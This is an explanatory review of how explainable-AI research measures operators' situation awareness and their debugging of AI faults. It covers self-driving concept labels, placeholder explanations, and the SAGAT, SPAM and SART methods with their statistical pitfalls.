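# Situation awareness and debugging as tests of explainable AI

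## What does it mean to judge an explanation by awareness or by debugging?

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Much of the need for it comes from deep neural networks, which compute their outputs from very large numbers of learned weights that nobody can read as reasons. An explanation is information given to a person about why a system behaves as it does or what it will do next. Researchers have many ways to produce explanations and nearly as many to judge them. Two of the ways to judge them are based on what people can do with an explanation. The first is whether a person working with the system keeps an accurate picture of what is happening, which researchers call situation awareness. The second is whether a person can debug the system by finding its faults, working out their causes and correcting them.

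A road test of a self-driving car shows why the same people may need explanations for both awareness and debugging. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, put an experienced safety driver behind the wheel on closed ground to take over if the car did something unsafe. The car kept stopping at one spot next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought it was stopping for the cone. But shortly before the car stopped, the probability beside the dashboard label "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although no vehicle stood ahead. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place, with much the same speed and probability curves.

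While the car is moving, the driver has to know whether it is about to brake. Debugging comes later, when somebody has to find out why the car's planning software registers a vehicle on an empty stretch of road. The test answered only part of the debugging question. Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause, but did not reveal what in the scene triggered the label. Kenny and colleagues concede that their method cannot identify the trigger. It can show that a scene resembles training scenes of a certain type, but not how they are similar.

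### Kinds of explanation

The dashboard in that car displayed concept labels, which name a situation or object in human terms and give the system's probability for it. The car's planner generates a set of candidate paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and takes the one with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues replaced the last scoring step with a classifier that turns each candidate into probabilities for named situations, followed by a new scoring layer that receives only those probabilities. The labels are therefore part of the decision. Researchers call this property faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what drives the system's behaviour.

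A faithful label can still be wrong about the road, as it was for the phantom vehicle. On held-out data, only 23% of the classifier's positive labels matched the scene. A driver who read the display as a description of the street would often have been wrong. The display was much more useful as an account of what the planner was responding to.

Other experiments use other kinds of explanation. A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map, and for text they highlight words. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple tests that ends in an output, and it may be the system itself or a simplified imitation of it. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as "the car would have driven on if the object had stood a metre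 further left." Example-based explanations present earlier cases that the system treats as similar to the current one. Text rationales give reasons in ordinary sentences. A language model can write them fluently, but their fluency is no evidence that they describe how the system computed its output.

An explanation may be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model as a whole. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on language-processing systems, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) say that a global explanation of a complex model leaves out so much detail that people miss the less obvious faults. Local explanations keep the detail, but somebody has to read them example by example.

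### Situation awareness and mental models

Situation awareness first drew attention in aviation, as automation spread through cockpits and pilots needed to keep track of what the aircraft was doing. The usual definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who specialises in human factors, and a committee of experts adopts it in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what state they will be in shortly. For an operator, meaning anyone who works with or supervises a system while it runs, each level turns into questions. The safety driver approaching the cone might face these:

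- Perception: which label has the highest probability on the display right now?
- Comprehension: is the car slowing for something that is really on the road?
- Projection: will the car come to a halt in the next few seconds?

An experimenter can look up the answer to each question and mark the operator's response right or wrong. Researchers call these questions probes and have built several instruments for asking them.

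A mental model is a person's lasting set of beliefs about how the system works, whereas situation awareness concerns the current situation and goes out of date as soon as that situation changes. The National Academies committee describes a person's picture of the current situation as needing constant updating within a more stable and general mental model. For example, the belief that a car stops for cones is part of a mental model, while knowing that it is about to stop is situation awareness.

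The two can come apart. So long as the cone stood at the stopping place, a driver with the cone theory would have predicted every stop correctly. The projection was right and the theory behind it was wrong, and the error would have surfaced only at another cone, or when somebody moved this one. A high score on awareness is thus no proof of a sound mental model. Nor does a sound mental model guarantee awareness, since a driver who understands the planner perfectly may be looking out of the side window. (AI researchers also speak of the "situational awareness" of a language model, meaning the model's information about its own circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test; that is a different subject.)

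### Debugging

Unlike programmers, who mostly agree about what a bug is, machine-learning researchers use the word in different ways. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that some meant mistakes in the code and others meant an especially damaging or inexplicable error on test data. They adopt a broader definition, under which a bug is any contamination in the learning or prediction process that makes a model give wrong outputs or learn associations that lead to wrong outputs. A common case is the spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. In one widely used collection of newsgroup posts, certain punctuation marks appear more often under some topics only because of the writers' habits, and a classifier can learn to sort posts by punctuation.

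Researchers also use the verb "debug" loosely. For some, debugging ends when they know the cause of an error, while others, including Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, also require fixing or mitigating the error. It is clearer to separate three stages: detection (noticing that the system has a fault), diagnosis (identifying the cause) and repair (changing the data, the model or the training to remove the fault). An explanation can help at one stage and be useless at the next. In the cone case, anyone could detect the fault because the car stopped for no apparent reason. The labels helped with diagnosis, but Kenny and colleagues report no repair.

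Faults are much harder to detect when the car's behaviour looks right. In another of their tests, the car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, but the "Close to cyclist" label stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis justified this caution. The planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit the rider, and only a separate rule-based safety system had overruled it. A driver could have correctly predicted that the car would stop without noticing this fault, which was exposed by the explanation's failure to identify the cyclist.

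The person who finds a fault doesn't have to be the one who fixes it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguish the people who inspect explanations and give feedback from the developers who train the model. Doctors, for example, might identify bad reasons behind the predictions of a medical records classifier and leave the retraining to engineers.

### Trust, satisfaction and agreement

Many evaluations of explanations ask people whether they are satisfied with the explanation or trust the system, or count how often people follow its advice. These evaluations measure neither awareness nor debugging. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. That feeling matters to anyone who wants people to adopt a product, but a false explanation can produce it too. If the dashboard had announced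 "stopping for cone", the explanation would have been wrong even though it matched the driver's own theory and everything visible through the windscreen.

The same question can serve both purposes. In a table of what prompts users to seek explanations, Hoffman and colleagues list "What will it do next?" and give the user's goal as a feeling of trust. When a researcher puts that question to the user as a probe, it tests projection, and the answer can be scored as right or wrong.

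Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared the two sorts of measure directly. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the public pension, and scored each choice against an online calculator. During practice, one group received no explanations and a second received useful ones, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file late to get larger monthly payments. A third received placeholder explanations, which look like reasons but add nothing, such as that filing at 70 is best because it produces the most benefits in the long run. On a later test without help, choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placeholders and 2.87 after none.

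Satisfaction with the AI agent, however, was statistically equivalent in the two groups that had received explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The result is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. For two other ratings, satisfaction with the practice session and the perceived power of the explanations, Shymanski and colleagues could establish neither a difference nor an equivalence. Both ratings were higher among people who made smaller errors, so they were somewhat informative, but mainly about how well the person had done. Useful explanations clearly beat placeholders, but their advantage over no explanation was significant for the bonus payments that participants earned and not for the size of their errors (p = 0.07).

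The earlier experiments that Shymanski and colleagues review mostly support the same conclusion. Eiband and colleagues found that placeholder explanations raised reported trust in a recommender of healthy choices just as real ones did, and Pias and colleagues found that placeholders raised agreement with an AI classifier. However, Nourani and colleagues found that meaningful and meaningless heatmaps left people with significantly different levels of confidence. Hoffman and colleagues also had eight volunteers try out their satisfaction scale. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and deliberately bad ones, some of them containing false statements, averaged 30, but the group was too small to establish this large difference statistically. People can often tell a careless explanation from a careful one, but a plausible explanation that is empty or false is harder to detect, and a rating scale does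 not help them detect it.

Another problem with measuring trust and agreement is that more is not always better. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where it is warranted. An operator who accepts more of a faulty system's advice is worse off. To tell whether a rise in agreement is an improvement, researchers must know which advice was correct, so they have to score against facts anyway. Awareness and debugging tests start from the facts, which means someone must know what was happening when the question was asked, or what is wrong with the model. Experimenters therefore often plant the fault themselves.

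### Kinds of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort evaluations into three types by how close they are to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, people who know the job do the actual task or a shortened version of it. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that researchers can test many lay participants at lower cost. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers compute some property of the explanation or model, such as how few features it uses, and treat it as a proxy for quality.

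Awareness and debugging are both things that people do, so the last method cannot measure either. It can still check whether an explanation is faithful before anyone relies on it. Most experiments on awareness and debugging use tasks that fall somewhere between the real task and the simplified one. In one of the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, participants predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, which is close to a projection question without the time pressure. In another, they say what would have to change for the output to be different, which is closer to diagnosis.

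Kenny and colleagues tested explanations both on the road and in an online simulation, and the comparison shows what the simpler test leaves out. After the road tests, they showed 120 people online a simulated version of the same events. Half saw the concept labels and half saw a generic explanation, and all rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first theory. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the labels and 5.46 without, a very large effect. But these participants could not watch a real car or take over its controls. They had also just read the rival theory on the screen, so a false label might have lowered their agreement too. The driver on the course could test a label by driving. For example, when the car got stuck beside parked vehicles at another spot, the driver manually moved it away from them, and it set off again.

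Hoffman and colleagues list what researchers measure: the goodness of the explanation as judged by other experts, user satisfaction, the user's mental model, curiosity, trust and reliance, and the joint performance of person and system. Situation awareness is not listed separately. It falls between the mental model and performance, since it draws on what the operator believes about the system and affects what the operator does next. Debugging is a kind of performance in which diagnosis depends heavily on the mental model. Hoffman and colleagues also hypothesise that good and satisfying explanations produce good mental models, which in turn produce appropriate trust and good performance. The pension experiment is evidence against using satisfaction as a proxy for those later steps.

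### Seconds and weeks

In practice, awareness and debugging differ most in how much time people have. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and anyone near a stationary car needed to know at once whether it was about to move. The cause came out three days later, when Waymo also promised a software change, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first, and so many requests arrived together that the replies were delayed. That diagnosis could help an engineer, but it came too late for a driver stuck behind one of the cars that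 Saturday.

An operator needs to understand the system's current state within seconds, before it changes. A user or developer who is debugging is looking for a defect that persists, and may spend minutes or weeks on it. The National Academies committee separates these two needs, using "display transparency" for a real-time view of what the system is doing and "explainability" for backward-looking information about its reasoning. The committee expects people under time pressure to decide mainly from the live display, and expects explanations to help them next time by improving their mental models.

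Systems that keep learning after deployment complicate this division because a once-accurate mental model may no longer fit. Some researchers conclude that operators will have to depend more on live displays. The committee reports that others doubt people in demanding military settings can spare the attention to review an AI system while it runs. These researchers would instead provide the information in training and briefings beforehand, or in reviews afterwards.

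## How is an operator's situation awareness measured?

Awareness of a changing situation is hard to measure because it goes out of date within seconds. If an experimenter asks a driver what the car is about to do, the car may do it before the driver finishes answering. Some researchers therefore pause the task to ask questions, while others ask very short questions as it runs. Others have operators rate their own awareness afterward, or ask nothing and study what operators do and look at.

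Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) combined 14 earlier reviews, covering at least 477 primary studies, in *Measuring Situation Awareness* and counted 38 measurement tools. For most tools, they found little evidence of validity (measuring what the tool is supposed to measure) or reliability (giving consistent results). The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) had the most supporting evidence, and they recommend it as current best practice, although it is laborious to prepare and disruptive to use.

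### SAGAT

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator what was happening at that moment.

Most of the work is deciding beforehand what to ask. Awareness means knowing what matters for the job, not everything on the screen. Testers therefore start with a goal-directed task analysis, which *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes as a series of structured interviews with people who know the work. The testers use these interviews to build a hierarchy of the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision depends on.

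*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of such an analysis. Its 31 participants used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots search for a target, steering them and marking hazardous areas that the robots had no information about. One goal was to get as many working robots as possible close to the target in time, which required deciding whether enough time remained. To decide this, the operator has to know where the robots and the target are (perception), how far apart they are (comprehension) and how many robots can get near the target in the next few seconds (projection). The researchers turned requirements like these into probes, some of which participants answered by choosing among five options and others by marking squares on a grid.

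Next comes the timing of the freezes. Moens and colleagues collect the published rules:

- Give the operator three to five practice trials first.
- Don't freeze in the first three minutes, and leave three to six minutes between freezes.
- Choose the moments at random, so that nobody can prepare for them.
- Freeze at least two or three times per scenario, for no more than two minutes each.
- Ask about 10 to 15 probes per freeze, across all three levels, with every relevant display hidden.

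Researchers often relax these rules. Each robot task included two freezes but lasted only five minutes, which was too short for the recommended spacing of one freeze at three minutes and another at six.

Finally, the experimenter marks the answers. The simulator's log is enough for perception probes, since it records where every robot was. Comprehension probes often need an expert who knows the whole situation. With projection probes, the operator goes back to work after the freeze and may prevent the event that the probe was about. For example, an air traffic controller who correctly foresees that two aircraft will come too close will turn one of them away. To mark such answers fairly, the experimenter has to compare them with what would have happened without the intervention, either by consulting an expert or by running the simulator forward from the frozen moment.

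An operator can answer a page of probes only if the task can be paused. The safety driver in the road test by Kenny and colleagues could not have answered them at the wheel. For military field tests, Green and colleagues suggest adding a short simulator session or a separate, more tightly controlled exercise with pauses.

Control rooms have their own versions of the method. Nuclear plant operators monitor many readings that mostly change slowly, and they need to notice which ones have begun to move. Lau, Jamieson and Skraaning designed the Process Overview Measure to test this. Its probes concern recent, meaningful changes in the plant, such as whether a pressure has risen, fallen or stayed level, and the scoring relies on process experts. An older, related measure, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, has much less evidence behind it than SAGAT. Moens and colleagues report only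 four studies of its ability to detect differences, and it detected them in three.

### Does freezing the task distort the result?

One objection to SAGAT is that it interrupts the work. Eleven studies looked for harm to performance or workload (the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available), and none found any, though participants in some studies complained about the disruption. A freeze might also change awareness without affecting performance, since a probe about altitudes reminds the operator that altitudes matter. Moens and colleagues regard that question as open.

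The other objection is that SAGAT tests memory. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) points out that a controller doesn't need to remember an aircraft's call sign while it is on the screen, only where to find it. Earlier research had found that controllers were sometimes surprisingly bad at SAGAT questions about information normally in front of them.

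Defenders of SAGAT reply that a meta-analysis found no relationship between people's SAGAT scores and their working memory. That is good evidence that memory capacity doesn't limit the scores, but it doesn't address the objection from Durso and colleagues. A controller with an excellent memory may sensibly rely on the screen for a call sign instead of memorizing it, and so get the probe wrong. Whether that counts as poor awareness depends on the job, and researchers should decide this in the task analysis, before writing the probe.

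### What a score means

Suppose an operator answers nine four-option probes at each of five freezes and gets 27 of the 45 right, or 60%. Somebody who knew nothing would get about a quarter right by guessing, so the raw score overstates what the operator knew.

The usual correction assumes that the operator either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If *k* is the proportion known, the expected proportion correct is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting this to 0.60 and solving gives

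*k* = (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.47.

In other words, the operator knew 21 answers, guessed the other 24 and got six of those right. With yes/no probes, the same 27 correct answers would give (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20, or nine known answers and 18 correct guesses.

When every probe has the same number of options, the correction leaves the ranking of operators unchanged. It matters when the formats differ. If the perception probes have four options and the projection probes are yes/no, equal raw scores hide a large gap in knowledge. The correction also makes the crude assumption that operators guess blindly. An operator who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and one who knows that a reading usually stays level can do well without looking at it. Wattearachchi and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by telling participants to choose "I don't know" when unsure,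 but scores then also depend on how willing each participant is to guess.

Guessing is a serious problem when there are few probes. In each scenario, Durso and colleagues asked controllers three questions about the present and three about the future, each with two possible answers. In one analysis, they classed a controller as good on a type of question if at least two of the three answers were right. A controller who guessed every answer would have a 50% chance of being classed as good on that type.

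The 45 answers are also not independent. An operator who has confused two aircraft will probably give the wrong altitude, heading and future position, and a moment's distraction just before a freeze can spoil all nine answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error around 60% would be about 14 percentage points. But if answers within the same freeze have a correlation of 0.2, the 45 answers are equivalent to only 45/(1 + 8 × 0.2), or about 17, independent ones, and the margin grows to about 23 points.

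The same caution applies when researchers compare displays. In the robot study, 31 people each faced 28 probes in each of six tasks, for a total of 5,208. Treating every answer as a separate observation would overstate the sample size and make chance differences look significant. Wattearachchi and colleagues avoided this by averaging each person's answers within a task before making comparisons.

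Sources disagree about whether to merge SAGAT results for the three levels of situation awareness into one score. Moens and colleagues warn against it because a display might help perception and do nothing for projection. *Measures of Situation Awareness* (Fracker, 1991), a review for the US Air Force, recommends merging them for reliability. Adding correlated answers makes a score more reliable, while subtracting one correlated score from another removes much of what they share and leaves mostly random error.

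Both are right, but for different uses. In the example above, each level would have 15 probes, and even if the answers were independent, the difference between two levels would have a margin of error of about 35 points. That is too wide to conclude that an individual operator's perception is fine but their projection is weak. An average over many operators is more precise, so it is worth reporting the levels separately for a group.

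SAGAT's reliability in practice is unclear. Green and colleagues, relying on meta-analyses, call both SAGAT and its main rival, SPAM, reliable, but Moens and colleagues judge the evidence inconsistent. One study of nursing students reported values from 0.37 to 0.72 for Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items in a test agree with one another. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low agreement may mean that the probes are poor, but it may also mean that they cover several unrelated pieces of knowledge, as probes based on a thorough task analysis would tend to do.

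### SPAM

The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, keeps the task running and the displays visible while the operator answers questions about the situation. Since the operator can look up the answers, most are right, and the score is how long a correct answer takes. An operator who already knows the answer responds at once, one who knows where to look takes slightly longer, and one who has lost track has to search.

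In the study by Durso and colleagues, 12 experienced controllers, all instructors, handled simulated traffic. During the SPAM scenario a telephone line would ring, and the controller picked up when ready. The experimenter read out a question, such as which of two named aircraft was lower, and started a timer that stopped when the controller replied. On average the controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer.

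Separating the two delays keeps the wait for a free moment out of the awareness score. That wait seems to reflect more than workload, since controllers who were slower to pick up had detected more errors in an earlier team scenario. Durso and colleagues suggest that these controllers were absorbed in the current traffic and reluctant to turn away from it.

Letting operators choose when to take a question also biases the sample. People put off the question until things are quieter, so SPAM may miss the busy moments when awareness is most likely to fail. Critics add that SPAM scores correlate with workload and that answering the questions is extra work. Six of 15 studies that used SPAM found that it harmed performance or raised workload, but one construction study found it less intrusive than SAGAT.

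A question asked during the task can also direct the operator's attention. Durso and colleagues give the example of asking whether two named aircraft will be "traffic" for each other, meaning close enough to matter. For a controller who had missed the pair, that question is practically a warning, and it comes while the aircraft are still moving. A SAGAT probe can give the same hint, but the operator has to answer it before seeing the screen again. Experimenters can weaken the hint by also asking about harmless pairs, but they cannot remove it, so SPAM makes most sense where the task cannot be stopped.

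### SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, dispenses with facts about the situation. After the task, operators give ten ratings, usually from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands on their attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was). Four concern the supply of attention, such as how hard they were concentrating and how much capacity they had to spare. Three concern understanding, namely the quantity and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The score is

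awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

With these scales, the score can run from −14 to 46. Suppose an operator reports understanding of 15, demand of 9 and supply of 16. The score is 15 − (9 − 16) = 22. In a busier session, the operator reports the same understanding and the same supply of attention, but rates demand at 15. Measured awareness falls by six points, to 16, because the work was harder, even though reported understanding has not changed.

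This is why critics, as Green and colleagues report, say SART largely measures workload. Studies have found that it correlates with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Like all self-ratings, SART is also limited because people don't know what they have missed. An operator who never noticed the second aircraft has no reason to give a low rating. The outcome can also influence ratings made afterwards, so people who did well by luck may conclude they must have been aware.

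Most studies have found no significant correlation between SART scores and scores from probe-based methods such as SAGAT, though some have found moderate correlations. This suggests that the two kinds of method measure different things. One study also used QUASA, in which people answer probes and say how confident they are in each answer. SART scores correlated positively with people's confidence and negatively with their accuracy. This is only one study, but it supports the view that SART measures how confident operators feel.

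The robot experiment shows how the choice of instrument can alter a conclusion. In the second round of tasks, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to finish with their robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 with distance), but SART scores had no significant relationship with distance. Wattearachchi and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.51 between SAGAT and SART, which they interpret as agreement. But higher scores mean better awareness on both, so unless the minus sign is a misprint, people who answered more probes correctly tended to rate their own awareness lower.

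Confidence is still worth measuring because an operator who knows they have lost track will look again or slow things down, while one who is wrong but certain will carry on. But researchers need a factual score to tell whether that confidence is justified. SART takes a couple of minutes and needs no preparation, so it is easy to add to probes. If it replaces them, it has the same weakness as the satisfaction ratings in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues.

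### Observers, planted errors and eye tracking

An expert can also watch the operator and rate their awareness. Researchers use such ratings mostly in healthcare, where awareness is one item on checklists of non-technical skills such as teamwork. The observer doesn't interrupt the operator and can work from recordings. But observers can't see awareness directly, and on several of the checklists, including a widely used one for surgeons, they agreed less about awareness than about the other skills. A scale for rating infantry leaders did correlate with SAGAT, but the study had only 14 participants.

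Experimenters can also plant an error in the task and time how long the operator takes to notice it. In Durso and colleagues' study of air traffic controllers, the people playing pilots repeated instructions back wrongly or failed to follow them. This measures real awareness about as closely as a test can, since noticing such errors is the controller's job. But it produces very little data. Each scenario had only four errors that counted, and the controllers caught about half of them.

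Eye tracking continuously records where an operator's eyes rest, how often and for how long, without the need to ask questions. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, a systematic review, covered 25 articles that compared bodily measures, most commonly eye tracking, with SAGAT, SPAM or SART. In one cross-domain review that Moens and colleagues summarise, four of the ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation between its scores and at least one eye measure, which is easier to find when a study tests several. Most of the measures that correlated were under conscious control, such as how long people looked at something, rather than blink rate or pupil size.

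Even a perfect eye tracker would mostly capture perception. It could have recorded that the safety driver looked at the label "Approaching stopped vehicle", but not whether the driver realized that no vehicle was there. Workload, emotion, lighting and glasses also affect eye measures.

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) try to measure situation awareness without questions or wearable equipment. Their robot follows a person around a house, estimates from body position which objects the person must have seen, and continually updates a map of where the person believes things are. They tested the method in a simulator with a simulated person who noticed everything in view, so the evaluation could not test how the method handles real people overlooking things in plain sight.

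### Endsley's comparison

The most-cited comparison of SAGAT and SPAM is a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that covers 243 studies. It reports a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT, 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM. Sensitivity here is the percentage of studies in which the method detected a difference that the researchers expected to find, not the percentage of operators it classified correctly. For example, theory predicts that people who only supervise a fully automated system will understand the situation less well than people who do part of the work themselves, so a study counts as a success if the method detects that difference.

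The 94% figure for SAGAT also comes from a selected group of studies, the 64 that used it as intended, with proper freezes, separate analysis by level or by question, and enough participants. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5%. Leaving out studies that misapplied SAGAT is reasonable for judging what it can do at its best. For someone choosing a method that research teams will apply with the usual shortcuts, 85.5% is the better guide, and it reduces SAGAT's lead over SPAM from 30 points to about 21.

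A figure as high as 94% is also somewhat suspicious. Even a flawless instrument misses real differences when samples are small, so if the average study had an 80% chance of detecting the difference it was looking for, the instrument would score 80%. For the score to reach 94%, either the effects must have been very large or some failures must have gone unreported, perhaps because researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no difference. Analysing each question separately also gives a study many chances to find some difference.

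Endsley invented SAGAT, and all the evidence that Moens and colleagues present for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. They are somewhat reassured that the reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. Bakdash and colleagues have criticised an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting statistically significant results, which can inflate the apparent link between awareness and performance. There is still a strong case for preferring SAGAT to SART, based on the questions each method uses and the repeated failure of their scores to correlate. The case for preferring SAGAT to SPAM is weaker, and that choice depends largely on whether the task can be paused.

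### Is situation awareness one thing?

All of these comparisons assume that situation awareness exists, which some researchers doubt. One critic whom Moens and colleagues quote calls the term "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others accept the concept but think the three levels are too tidy. They argue that people's expectations guide where they look and what they see changes their expectations, so perception and projection continually influence each other. A third group argues that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. In an operating theatre, the anaesthetist and the surgeon may know different things, and what matters is whether the information reaches the right person in time, which probing the surgeon alone would not measure.

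Agreement has become harder because the term "situation awareness" has spread across many fields. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, sorted 2,860 empirical studies into 11 fields, from driving and medicine to sport and network security. In some of this work, researchers attribute situation awareness to a robot or a piece of software.

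Durso and colleagues tested whether situation awareness is a single construct, in which case a controller who scores well on one measure should also do well on the others. None of the three methods (SAGAT, SPAM or a shortened SART) predicted how many planted errors the controllers noticed when working alone. Controllers who caught more errors alone did not catch more when working with an assistant (a correlation of −0.18). Correct SAGAT answers about the present and about the future had a correlation of only 0.35, and the two had opposite relationships with how efficiently the controllers moved traffic. Durso and colleagues suggest that attending to the present may reduce attention to the future.

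With 12 controllers and a few two-option questions, chance could have produced much of this pattern. The measures were also noisy, which by itself lowers correlations. Fracker had already pointed out that when a measure doesn't behave as the theory predicts, either the measure or the theory may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

SAGAT's good record does not settle the matter either, because its probes follow the three-level definition, and researchers often validate other tools against SAGAT or that same definition. A method that accurately measured another kind of awareness would look poor by this standard. Moens and colleagues advise researchers to state which conception of awareness they are using and to publish their probes so that others can judge what the score covers. This advice is useful even to someone who thinks the concept is hopeless, because a finding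 such as "operators with this display knew the altitude of more aircraft" can hold without any theory of situation awareness.

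## What should an awareness test ask when an AI system is part of the situation?

Adding an AI system to a task gives the operator more to be aware of. An air traffic controller with an assistant that recommends headings has to follow both the aircraft and the assistant, which may be working from missing or outdated data. The National Academies committee's list of what people may need to know about an AI system includes the system's status and goals, the validity of its data, its confidence, its ability to do the job and its next actions, none of which a probe about altitude would test.

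Operators may also have to keep track of how tasks are divided between them and the AI system. With older automation the division was mostly fixed, so operators could learn it once and keep it as part of their mental model. The committee expects people and AI systems to pass tasks back and forth as conditions change, so an operator can be wrong about who is responsible for a task at a given moment.

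### SAFE-AI

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the AI system itself. It sorts explanations by which question they answer about the system.

Level 1, perception, covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. This is trivial for an image classifier that outputs a single label, but when a system takes in many readings and produces a long schedule, the hard part is picking out the few items a particular user needs.

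Level 2, comprehension, covers why the system acted as it did and what that means for the system's goals. Saliency maps belong at this level, as do explanations that mention a robot's objectives, costs or constraints. People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, such as the route the robot normally takes, so designers should work out the likely alternative. A level 2 explanation concerns one decision, so it may not help anyone predict the next one.

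Level 3, projection, covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to do something else. Sanneman and Shah distinguish forward simulation, in which the user works out the result of a change, from backward reasoning, in which the user works out what change would produce a desired result. Counterfactual explanations support backward reasoning. The same information can belong to different levels depending on its use. A list of steps is level 1 if it is the output of a planning program, but level 3 if a robot is carrying it out and the user wants to know what comes next.

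Sanneman and Shah propose adapting SAGAT to test explanations. The analyst starts with the usual goal-directed task analysis, but asks what each person needs to know about the AI system's behaviour, which depends on their role. In their example, a rover on another planet looks for water while an engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its study of rocks. The experimenter freezes a simulated mission at random moments and asks each of them different questions. While the rover drives between two sites, the engineer might have to say how much charge the battery has (level 1), how much power the rover needs to reach the next site (level 2), and whether it has enough to get there and do its scientific work (level 3).

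The second of those questions doesn't fit Sanneman and Shah's own definition of level 2. The power needed depends on the terrain and the motors, so an engineer could answer correctly without knowing why the rover chose that site. A question about comprehension of the AI system would be "Why did the rover choose this site over the nearer one?", but the answers would be much harder to mark. Sanneman and Shah propose the test but have not run it. They also point out that most research on situation awareness concerns fast-changing environments, so it is still unclear how well the framework suits slower work.

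### What a display should show

An older framework, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, has the same three levels but a different purpose. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) use it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, to describe what an automated agent's display should contain. At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it is considering. Level 3 adds the agent's predictions, its chances of success and any uncertainty about them.

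Endsley's levels describe what a person has to know, while the SAT model's levels describe what an interface has to provide. A display can therefore meet every requirement of the model even if the operator isn't looking at it. Designers can use the model as a checklist, and testers can use it to find topics for probe questions, but a completed checklist doesn't measure anyone's awareness. The checklist may also cover more than one person needs. For this reason, Sanneman and Shah start from the user's role and suggest selecting what the engineer or the scientist needs from a display built on the SAT model.

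Chen and colleagues also depart from Endsley by treating the levels as separable. They suggest that in an emergency an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning in between. That is sensible for a display, but an operator who reads a forecast off the screen can answer a projection (level 3) probe correctly without understanding the situation, so a good level 3 score is not evidence of comprehension.

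The frameworks place some of the same information at different levels. The SAT model puts an agent's goals at level 1, whereas Sanneman and Shah put them at level 2 because goals explain actions. The question "What is the robot trying to do?" could therefore count as perception in one study and comprehension in another. Sanneman and Shah include counterfactuals in level 3, but the SAT model does not. Chen and colleagues assign uncertainty to level 3, whereas the National Academies committee describes it at every level, since the data, the classification or the forecast may be unreliable. None of these choices is clearly wrong, but they make a claim such as "the display improved comprehension" hard to interpret without the wording of the probes.

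### Task, agent and teamwork

A designer who uses the three levels still has to choose what the questions are about. Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, divides the awareness that a human–AI team needs into awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork. For the air traffic controller, these would cover the aircraft, the assistant, and who is currently responsible for which aircraft. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, also include teamwork in a revised version of the SAT model. They want the agent and the person to show each other their goals, reasoning, predictions and contributions to shared tasks.

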